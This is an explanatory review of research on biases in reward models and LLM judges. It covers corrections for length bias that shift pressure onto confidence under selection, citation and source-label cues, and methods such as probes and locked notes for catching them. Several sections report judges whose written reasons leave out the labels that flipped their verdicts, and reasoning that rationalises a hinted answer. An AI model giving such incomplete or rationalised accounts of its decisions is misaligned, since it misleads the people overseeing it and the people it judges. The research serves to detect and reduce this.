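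Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by up to 5.3 percent, with the largest gains in safety (12.4 percent) and reasoning (7.1 percent). The two teams used different tests, so these figures don't show whether Crome is better than CausalRM. Crome's advantage is that people can read its edits and dispute the assumptions about quality in them, whereas CausalRM learns what counts as quality entirely from the preference labels.

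PRISM, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds a kernel-based penalty meant to keep the reward from depending on shortcut features.

### Why length bias returned under selection

A correction that works on fixed data can fail once developers use the reward model to select another model's answers or to train that model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied two published corrections to five reward models and tested the corrected models with best-of-N selection, in which an answering model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

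One correction, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and score, then subtracts that curve from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037.

But that correlation pools the answers to all prompts, while best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. An invented example with a straight line instead of a curve shows how much this can matter:

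| Question | Words in the answer | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in February 1900 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Days in February 1900 | 200 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| How to change a tyre | 500 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| How to change a tyre | 600 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

Across all four answers, the original score rises by one point per 100 words, so subtracting that amount reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero. But most of that slope came from the difference between the two questions. Within each question, the longer answer originally scored 0.2 points higher than the shorter one. After the correction, it scores 0.8 points lower, so selection now favours the shorter answer more strongly than it used to favour the longer one.

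Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in real reward models. After the correction, all four of the stronger reward models favoured shorter answers within AlpacaEval prompts, and three of them depended on length more than before.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four stronger ones did so more than before it. This could happen if hard problems have long answers with low scores. The overall line of score against length would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would add points for length.

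The effect on the quality of the selected answers was less consistent. Compared with no correction, the AlpacaEval win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. All of these would have counted as successes if measured by the pooled correlation.

### When pressure moves to another cue

A correction can also work for its own cue and strengthen a different one. Suppose a developer trains an answering model to get higher rewards, with a penalty β for drifting away from its original behaviour. In a simplified case, where the features of its answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them, training changes their averages by

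Σc / β

Here c contains the reward for each feature, and Σ describes how the features vary together in the original model's answers.

In this example, length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a reward of 1, and β is 1. Longer answers contain more caveats, so we assume a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. Training then raises each feature by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, training instead lowers average length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1. The reward for length had unintentionally been limiting the growth of confidence.

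If length and confidence had been uncorrelated in the original model's answers, confidence would have risen by 1 with or without the correction. Whether the correction has a side effect therefore depends on the model that writes the answers. Testing the reward model on fixed answers cannot show whether a side effect will occur.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test data the same and vary only the original answering model. The four cases they construct end in success, success with a side effect, a shift to another cue, and a loss of real quality. Even a benchmark that included the true quality of every test answer would give all four cases the same score.

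They also trained a small Llama model with a reward model from the Skywork series, subtracting from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these problems.

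Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change, but the comparison does not show how. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to pressure moving from length to confidence. The model may also have dropped caveats because they take up space, and shorter answers may have left less room to work out the facts.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but it is also related to length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter, so a penalty for length could favour sycophancy in some settings.

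Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking whether a corrected reward model has shifted to another cue by using it for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different answering models. They also recommend measuring the quality of the resulting answers along with their length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on bias correction in their survey reported enough to rule out such a shift. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, in two cases only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the correction. Of the other 25, 12 showed better answers after selection or training but did not report what happened to a stated set of other cues.

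The results for CausalRM and InfoRM also show why a test on fixed data is not enough. In dialogues, the planted phrase had affected InfoRM much less than the standard reward model. But when Yang and colleagues used InfoRM to train a model on mathematics, the model's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 48.0 percent while its predicted reward stayed high. Training with CausalRM instead raised accuracy to 74.0 percent. This is good evidence for CausalRM on this task, although the length comparison used existing solutions rather than the trained model's own answers.

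### The price of telling a judge to ignore a cue

The easiest correction for an LLM judge is an instruction to ignore the cue. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested how far instructions to ignore citations can go before the judge stops detecting real differences. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, contains pairs of answers, one of which displays source titles, reference markers or blocks of evidence.

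Citations strongly affected which answer the judges chose. When two answers to a HotpotQA question, which requires combining several facts, had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 percent, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 percent. Extra length did not explain the effect. Source labels without any evidence also had a strong effect.

The researchers then used five prompts of increasing strictness. The mildest asks for the better answer, and the strictest requires a tie whenever both final answers are correct. In one group of 100 pairs, the answer with citations was slightly less specific. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 50.5 percent of the time with the mildest prompt and never with stricter ones. Most of these verdicts became ties, which is reasonable because people also saw little difference, with both human annotators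 preferring the plain answer in only 1 pair.

In another group, the answer with citations reached the correct final answer but left out a necessary step in the evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. With the mildest prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer every time, so there was no citation bias to correct in these pairs. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 2 percent of the time, and Claude and DeepSeek chose it 11 to 15 percent of the time. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

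That result is partly due to the prompt, which told the judges to disregard missing steps. The second-strictest prompt is a fairer test because it told them to choose between two correct answers by how complete the evidence was. Claude still chose the better answer only 71.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek 79.0 percent. On a second set of 50 pairs about financial calculations, DeepSeek fell to 46 percent with this prompt, but Claude stayed at 94 percent.

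Even with strict prompts, the judges chose a right answer over a wrong one at least 93 percent of the time, so a developer who tested only obvious mistakes would not have noticed the problem. The lost distinctions matter more when both answering models are good, because most of their answers will be correct and the judge has to compare how well each model supports its answer.

Zhao and colleagues recovered the distinctions with TRACE, a procedure that splits the judge's task into two calls. The first rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields for the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them and any missing support. It also removes source titles and reference markers. The second compares the records without access to the original answers. With TRACE, the judges chose the better answer in 96.5 to 100 percent of the pairs from the second group, and never chose the worse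 one with citations. TRACE cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call.

TRACE resembles a generator and predictor, except that its first step writes a summary instead of selecting words. It has a similar weakness, because the first call reads everything and may already make most of the decision when it records that support is missing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the high success rate does not show how much the second call contributes. Still, a person can compare each record with the original answer, which is impossible with DIBJudge's vectors.

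### Can a judge correct itself?

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that require no training. The first adds a warning to the prompt that describes the cue. The second, self-debiasing, lets the judge reach a verdict as usual, then asks it to criticise that verdict for signs of the bias and decide again.

The tests covered seven cues and three judges, usually with 500 examples per cue. Self-debiasing did better than the ordinary prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of cue and judge. The exception was answer order with gpt-oss-120b, where the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped fell from 80.0 to 78.2 percent. Warnings helped in 13 combinations and hurt slightly in 7. The warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges.

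The table gives the percentage of correct choices for two of the cues. In the citation test, a language model added invented studies and institutions to the wrong answers.

| Cue and judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations: Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Invented citations: gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Invented citations: Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
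| Length: Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Length: gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Length: Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Warnings worked better for citations, while self-debiasing worked better for length. Claude got 106 cases wrong, whether because of invented citations or for another reason. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-debiasing 28. Unlike self-debiasing, a warning comes before the judge has reached a verdict it could defend. When Claude critiqued its own verdicts, it often recognised that a citation was invented and its claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant.

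Yin and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect bias in verdicts. On the three cues that were new to the model, its feedback made the judge less accurate in 5 of 9 combinations. The feedback also reduced Gemma's consistency across answer orders from 83.7 to 60.4 percent, although the model's training had covered order bias.

These results are compatible with those from TraceJudgeBench, because most of the tests paired a correct answer with a wrong one, and strict prompts did little harm on such pairs in TraceJudgeBench too. It is still unknown whether judges can detect smaller differences in quality after self-debiasing. The cues were also unusually easy for the judge to name, because the critique prompt described the one bias that the researchers had planted.

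When asked instead to look for "any systematic bias", Claude did just as well on answer order as with a specific description. But its accuracy with invented citations was 80.8 percent, only 2 points higher than with the ordinary prompt, and its accuracy on length was 94.8 percent, compared with 98.6 percent when the critique prompt named the cue. Listing all seven biases, without saying which one applied, recovered most of the difference, raising accuracy to 84.4 percent for invented citations and 97.8 percent for length.

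## Do a judge's written reasons name the cues that moved its verdict?

Researchers have tested whether an LLM judge's explanations would reveal a spurious cue by attaching a label to a text, such as its supposed source, and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the label.

### Labels for source and date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare pairs of texts. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt included a one-sentence label for each text. One label might be "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", and the other might date its text to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the judge again without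 changing the texts or their order. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most random variation from a model's output.

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72 percent of the time when these date labels marked it as new and 42 percent when they marked it as old. The verdict shift is the difference, 30 percentage points. A preference for the first position cannot explain it, because the order was the same in both runs.

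| Labels compared | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New over old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown source | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The smallest shifts could be due to chance. Even if only five verdicts flipped, all in the same direction, random flips would produce that agreement one time in 16. The main evidence for ranking language models above unknown sources is therefore that all four small shifts go in the same direction.

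Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but they compute a net difference, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. So a shift of 30 points means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts flipped.

The acknowledgment rate, the share of explanations that mention the label, was zero for both judges, both datasets and every label. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. So for GPT-4o on ELI5, swapping the date labels reversed the verdict in at least 30 pairs without either explanation mentioning a date.

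### One application, two decisions

*The Silent Judge* contains no examples of these explanations, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one version and approved the other.

Both explanations discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. When Claude rejected the application, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved the application, it treated the same ratio as a concern that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. A loan officer who read only one explanation would probably find it sensible, because the ratio is real and relevant, and would have to read both to see the problem.

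Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for mentions of religion only in responses where the decision had flipped. Claude mentioned it in 12.4 percent of those responses, counting even statements that religion was not a factor.

Models sometimes cite such attributes. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and called a bias hidden if the model cited the attribute in at most 30 percent of the cases where its decision flipped. Their tables cover attributes that were a hidden bias for at least one model. Of the combinations of model and attribute in those tables that were not hidden biases, 83 percent were excluded because the model cited the attribute too often.

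### Which judges mention the label?

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the label test in *The Judge Who Never Admits* with six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They again used 100 pairs from each dataset, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical to those in the earlier study, so they probably don't come from a second test of that judge.

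The acknowledgment rate for source labels was at most 2 percent for every judge on both datasets, even though these labels shifted Gemma's verdicts on LitBench by 45 points. Age labels shifted Claude's verdicts by 21 points on ELI5 and 29 on LitBench but did not appear in its written reasons.

The labels "educated" and "uneducated" produced the highest acknowledgment rates:

| Judge | Mentioned education, ELI5 (%) | Mentioned education, LitBench (%) | Verdict shift, LitBench (points) |
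|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3.5 | 3.0 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0 | 1.5 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.0 | 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.0 | 6.5 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0 | 13.0 | 74 |

These rates cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label did not affect, so a low rate alone does not prove that a judge left anything out. But too many verdicts flipped for the unaffected ones to fully explain the low rates. Of the 200 explanations Qwen wrote for the 100 pairs of stories, 26 (13 percent) mentioned education, while its verdict flipped on at least 74 pairs. Even if each mention belonged to a different flipped pair, Qwen never mentioned education in at least 48 flipped pairs. The same calculation gives at least 62 for Claude.

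The judges that mentioned labels did so much less often for stories than for factual answers. The date appeared in 46 percent of Gemma's explanations on ELI5 and in none on LitBench, although Gemma's verdicts on LitBench shifted by 31 points. A date may be a legitimate consideration for a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date, but it is harder to justify preferring a story because it is from 2025.

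Marioriyad and colleagues also conclude that creative writing makes judges more sensitive to labels. Their results support this for source labels, where GPT-4o's shift rose from 6 points on ELI5 to 16 on LitBench and Qwen's from 7 to 25. But date labels had a larger effect on ELI5 than on LitBench for five of the six judges, including Llama, whose shift was 37 points on ELI5 and 14 on LitBench.

A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations on ELI5, but its verdicts shifted by a net of only 3 points. Some individual verdicts may have depended on ethnicity, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure. A developer who searched the explanations for bias would have found many mentions of ethnicity, which had little net effect, and almost none of source, which had a larger one. Gender labels had little effect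 on any judge, and no judge mentioned them.

### What a flipped verdict proves

Suppose a judge prefers answer A when A is labeled "expert" and B is labeled "unknown", but prefers B when the labels are swapped. If the judge gives the same verdicts on repeated runs, the labels mattered for this pair. The swap does not show whether "expert" helped one answer or "unknown" hurt the other. It also does not show that the labels were the only reason, because the judge may have weighed the content too and found the answers close.

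If the judge writes that A is clearer, clarity may have contributed to the verdict. But A was just as clear after the swap, so an explanation that leaves out the label is incomplete. Researchers can also use counterfactual edits to check explanations of reward models.

An average shift is weaker evidence about any single verdict. From the loan study's reported effect for religion and its p-value, we can estimate that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were due to random variation or an unrelated reaction to the changed wording, a similar number of the 220 probably were too. Religion would then have decided only about 90 of the 220, and the totals don't show which ones. The application described above may not be one of them.

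Finding out whether a label decided a particular verdict would require running both versions of that pair several times, and the result would apply only to that judge and prompt.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning a hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not prove that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is unfaithful. They reason that a model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so any short account in words has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete and still reflect part of how the model reached its answer.

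Zaman and Srivastava tested whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers to multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to an answer the model had not chosen. It was either a Stanford professor's recommendation, a metadata tag containing the answer, or black squares marking it. Three small models did not acknowledge the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where it changed their answer. Zaman and Srivastava then examined those cases in several ways.

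The first test replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. For Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares, the answer changed in 58 of 95 cases on one set of science questions. Results varied widely. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B changed its answer in 45 percent of cases on the same set but in none of 83 cases on another. A related test retrained a model to make one step of the reasoning less likely, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, this test found at least one influential step in more than half of the cases it could assess.

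Next, they sampled each model's reasoning up to 128 times per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k samples would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this probability was close to 0.9 at k = 16. They take the increase with k as evidence that a single sample is often incomplete. But the probability would rise in this way even if acknowledgments were rare and random. If each sample had a 13 percent chance of acknowledging the hint, the probability of at least one acknowledgment in 16 would be

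1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89

They reply that if acknowledgments were random, the probability should rise by a similar amount for every hint, but it barely rose for the metadata and the black squares. This could also happen if models almost never acknowledge those two hints. In either case, a student who receives one explanation for a mark does not benefit from 15 others the judge might have written.

The most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can change the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, c the reasoning from the run without the hint, and c_h the reasoning from the run with it. Then, averaged over questions,

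direct effect = p(with hint, c) − p(without hint, c)

indirect effect = p(without hint, c_h) − p(without hint, c)

For example, suppose p is 0.10 without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises p to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the hint but keeping the new reasoning gives 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.50. Most of the hint's influence here passes through the written reasoning.

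With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so the reasoning had influenced the answer even though it didn't mention the professor. Results for two larger models were broadly similar, with some exceptions.

The evidence has a technical weakness because the model that checked for acknowledgments found only 31 percent of those human annotators had marked, although it agreed with the annotators 80 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that alter the reasoning, using only cases without any words from the hint, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

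One of their examples shows why influential reasoning can still hide a cue. The model was asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it reasoned that the path must be complete and correctly answered "closed". With a metadata tag favouring "open", it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. That argument might well persuade the model, or a reader, even without the tag. But a reader can't tell from the text why the model switched from "complete" to "unobstructed".

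The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as faithful. The experiments are good evidence that reasoning can help produce an answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, but this doesn't make such reasoning more useful for finding the hint.

### Does the objection apply to graders?

In both studies with planted labels, the prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason second. If a judge followed this order, its explanation could not have influenced its verdict, so the indirect effect is zero and the main defence of chain of thought does not apply. That defence could apply to judges that reason first, as the MT-Bench prompt requires. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) goes further and makes the judge lock in its evidence before scoring.

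The incompleteness argument applies more readily. The prompt asked for a brief explanation, which leaves little room to list every influence. It also asked why the chosen response was better, not why the judge had chosen it. A source label does not make an answer better, so a judge that left it out was arguably following instructions. A fairer test, which neither study ran, would ask what affected the verdict and allow a longer reply.

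A misleading explanation is also harder to recognise in grading than in multiple-choice questions. A model defending a wrong multiple-choice option often has to include a mistake, such as claiming that a working circuit is open, but a judge comparing two decent answers can usually find something true to praise in either one. If swapping the answers' labels changes its verdict, the judge can praise one answer as more detailed the first time and the other as more concise the second. Both statements may be accurate, in which case checking them against the answers would reveal nothing wrong.

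### Detecting the influence before the reasoning starts

If the written reasons leave out a cue, the model's activations may still contain traces of it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such traces in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They studied motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts a hinted answer and then argues for it as if it had reached it independently.

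The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag, or an earlier answer that the researchers had put in the model's mouth. The researchers compared the two answers to sort the hinted responses into three groups:

- Motivated: the model switches to the hinted answer.
- Resistant: the model keeps its original answer despite the hint.
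- Aligned: the model gives the hinted answer, but would have given it anyway.

They then trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts the group from the activations. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", so the probe could not rely on explicit mentions of the hint.

One version of the probe used activations from just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. It distinguished motivated cases from the other two groups with an AUC of 65 to 82 percent. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case from the other groups, and guessing would give 50 percent.

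Mirtaheri and Belkin also asked GPT-5-nano to read the full reasoning and judge whether the hint had caused the answer. The early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano at distinguishing motivated from aligned cases, without using any of the reasoning. A probe on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. On one science question, a metadata hint changed Qwen-3-8B's answer from A to B. GPT-5-nano found no sign of this in the reasoning, but the probe gave the response a score of 0.954 out of 1 for being motivated.

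The early result fits the idea that the model commits to an answer and then writes reasons to support it, but other explanations are possible. A model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to sway, so the probe may partly detect uncertainty. It may also detect a conflict between the hint and the answer the model already favours, which is what separates motivated from aligned cases. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probe uses and whether those features cause the motivated reasoning.

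Their tasks only partly resemble grading. Comparing two answers is like a multiple-choice question with two options, and an "expert" label works somewhat like a hint. But their hints give the answer outright, while length or formatting only makes one answer more attractive. Their questions also have correct answers, unlike a choice between two stories. To use the probe, a developer would need access to the judge's activations, which outside users of GPT-4o do not have. The developer would also have to know the cue already, because training the probe requires examples with and without it.

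In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied grading more directly, by having judges score answers from 1 to 10 before and after adding cues such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". For three open judges, they estimated a direction for each cue, which is a pattern of change in the activations that accompanies the biased scores. Adding this pattern to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased scoring, and subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer brought the score back close to the original. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the directions can control the scores rather than merely accompany them.

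A simple predictor based on these directions could also identify when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in training, compared with about 0.63 for a language model given only the text. The cues were the same kinds as in training, so this does not show that the predictor would work on unfamiliar kinds. Xu and colleagues had the judges score without written reasoning by default, and they did not test whether a judge's explanation would mention a cue that had lowered its score.

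## Can a judge be made to decide from the reasons it gives?

LLM judges rarely mention a planted label in their written reasons, even when the label changes their verdict. One possible remedy is to make the verdict depend on the reasons. In a generator-predictor model, the generator selects words from the input as a rationale, and the predictor decides from those words alone. A judge that writes its reasons first also produces a rationale and then a decision, but it still has access to the whole prompt, including the answers and any labels, when it writes its verdict. The verdict may therefore have little to do with the reasons.

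Researchers have tried to strengthen the connection by changing the judging procedure, and by training judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts.

### The same texts under different labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a procedure in which the judge has to write down its evidence before scoring. To measure whether this helps, the researchers define a judge as cue-invariant if changing the cues, while keeping the texts fixed, changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations. If X stands for the texts, C for the cues, r for the verdict and e for the explanation, then

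Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where φ(e) is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording fits a label. They describe cue invariance as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A judge that called every pair a tie and always gave the same explanation would be perfectly cue-invariant, and useless.

The judges compared two summaries of the same document. One label said that a summary came from a large language model ("LLM"), the other that it came from a traditional program that copies sentences out of the document ("TradML"). There were five conditions:

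- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: the labels are correct.
- Flip: the labels are swapped.
- Placebo: the labels are badges that sound credible but carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then learns the correct ones and may revise its verdict.

The researchers built a new dataset of 1,000 summaries because the judges might have seen well-known benchmarks in training. At first, the judges preferred the language model's summary to the traditional one in at least 97 percent of comparisons, apparently because it was better. Most of the tests therefore used two paraphrases by the same language model, so even the "correct" labels were wrong about one of them. Two people each compared the summaries of 100 documents and saw no clear winner in 94 and 92 cases, respectively.

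The measure of anchoring in verdicts compares each labelled condition with the blind one. It is the share of all movement that goes towards the verdict the label favours:

anchoring = (movement towards the favoured verdict) / (all movement, including towards a tie)

When Gemma-2-9B judged by a list of criteria, for example, it chose the first summary in 9.7 percent of blind comparisons and in 68.0 percent when that summary had the "LLM" label. The label also raised its choices of the second summary from 6.3 to 10.5 percent. Anchoring is therefore 58.3 / (58.3 + 4.2) = 0.93. Because this is a ratio, it can be high even when hardly any verdicts change. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77 under the new procedure, although only 1.0 percent of its verdicts moved towards the label and 0.3 percent away from it.

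### Notes first, then scores

The procedure, proof-before-preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support it. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now locked. The judge uses only these notes to give each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. A weighted sum of the scores determines the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

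The researchers compared this with a baseline, which asks for a verdict and a brief explanation, and with structured reasoning, which names the same four criteria but doesn't lock anything. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the five judges, in percent or percentage points. The last two rows come from tests in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more assertive.

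| Measure | Baseline | Structured reasoning | Proof-before-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Ties with "correct" labels | 0 | 8–22 | 83–93 |
| Shift towards the summary labelled "LLM" | 29–49 | 55–71 | 1 or less |
| Verdicts revised after the reveal | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the more assertive summary | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

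Proof-before-preference did best on every measure of bias, but part of its lead comes from ties. The baseline judges never declared a tie, so they had to choose between two nearly identical summaries, and a label can easily decide which one they pick. Most verdicts under proof-before-preference were ties to begin with.

The comparison with structured reasoning is more informative, because judges using it also declared many ties without labels. Once the labels appeared, most of those ties turned into a preference for the "LLM" summary, while the ties under proof-before-preference remained. Judgments shifted more under structured reasoning than in the baseline, but this is partly an artefact, because three baseline judges chose the "LLM" summary every time and so could not have shifted further.

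The flipped labels make the baseline results harder to interpret. When the "LLM" label was moved to the second summary, all five judges still chose the first summary at least 75 percent of the time, and three chose it exactly as often as before. If the label had attracted them, their verdicts should have moved with it. Something other than the label's meaning, perhaps the mere presence of labels, seems to have led them to favour the first summary. The paper's main text and appendix also give conflicting descriptions of which verdict the flipped labels favour, so the baseline shows almost no anchoring under one description and a lot under the other.

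The high revision rates have a similar problem. A judge told that its labels were wrong may treat this as a request to change its answer, regardless of how it assesses the summaries.

### Anchoring in the reasons

A label can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. To measure this, the researchers took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels, and converted each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning. Explanation drift is

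(1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors) / 2

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. With labels, the reported drift was 0.75 to 0.81. By this formula, a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two English explanations of the same verdict. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

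The values were more plausible in the test with padding: 0.14 to 0.18 for the baseline, 0.22 to 0.28 for structured reasoning and 0.08 to 0.11 for proof-before-preference. The explanations therefore changed least under proof-before-preference.

Another measure scores an explanation 1 if its vector is closer to a description of the side the label favours, and 0 if it is closer to a description of the opposite side. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, which the researchers treat as strong alignment with the label. But explanations unrelated to either description would average about 0.5, so 0.43 is evidence of alignment only if the average is lower without labels.

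### Can a cue get into the notes?

Locking the notes prevents the judge from rewriting its evidence to fit a verdict it has already given, but a cue can still affect which evidence it writes down. In the printed prompt, the labels appear next to the summaries while the judge takes notes. A judge biased towards text labelled "LLM" could quote the best sentence of the summary with that label and the clumsiest sentence of the other. Both quotations would be accurate, but scores based only on these notes would still favour the summary labelled "LLM". The generator in a rationale model can similarly encode a label in its choice of words.

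The prompt also contains the full summaries, so only the instruction to score from the notes alone keeps the judge from using them.

Both gaps are easy to narrow. The model could write the notes in one call without seeing any labels, then score them in a second call without seeing the summaries, much as TRACE does with its records. This would exclude a source label completely. Padding and tone are harder to exclude, because the model has to read the text that contains them to write the notes. In the test with padding, 15 to 26 percent of explanations under proof-before-preference still had wording that matched the cue, although the verdicts hardly changed.

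Neither summary was better in most of the pairs, so the experiment also doesn't show whether judges that use locked notes can still recognise a real difference. This matters because strict instructions to ignore citations led other judges to call clearly unequal answers a tie. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so the smaller differences between judges may be due to chance.

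### Scoring reasons against human reasons

A judge could also learn to give better reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a measure called Rationale Consistency. It starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences between two answers. GPT-5 split these explanations into short, specific points, leaving out vague ones, and the researchers kept 1,000 examples with three to seven points each. A judge has to list five reasons in order of importance before its verdict. Another language model then compares the two lists and gives each match a score s between 0 and 1. For each example,

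consistency = (highest possible sum of s, using every reason at most once) / (number of human reasons)

The final figure is the average over all examples. Without the one-to-one rule, a broad reason such as "A ignores the instructions" could earn credit for several faults.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotators preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 found three of these four points, scoring 75 percent, while o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B for saying that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but did not check whether they were.

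This difference also appeared across the dataset. o3 and o3-mini chose the annotators' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro. The best of the 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, had a consistency score of only about 0.4. The scores changed little when a different model compared the lists, and the models ranked similarly on a second dataset about creative writing.

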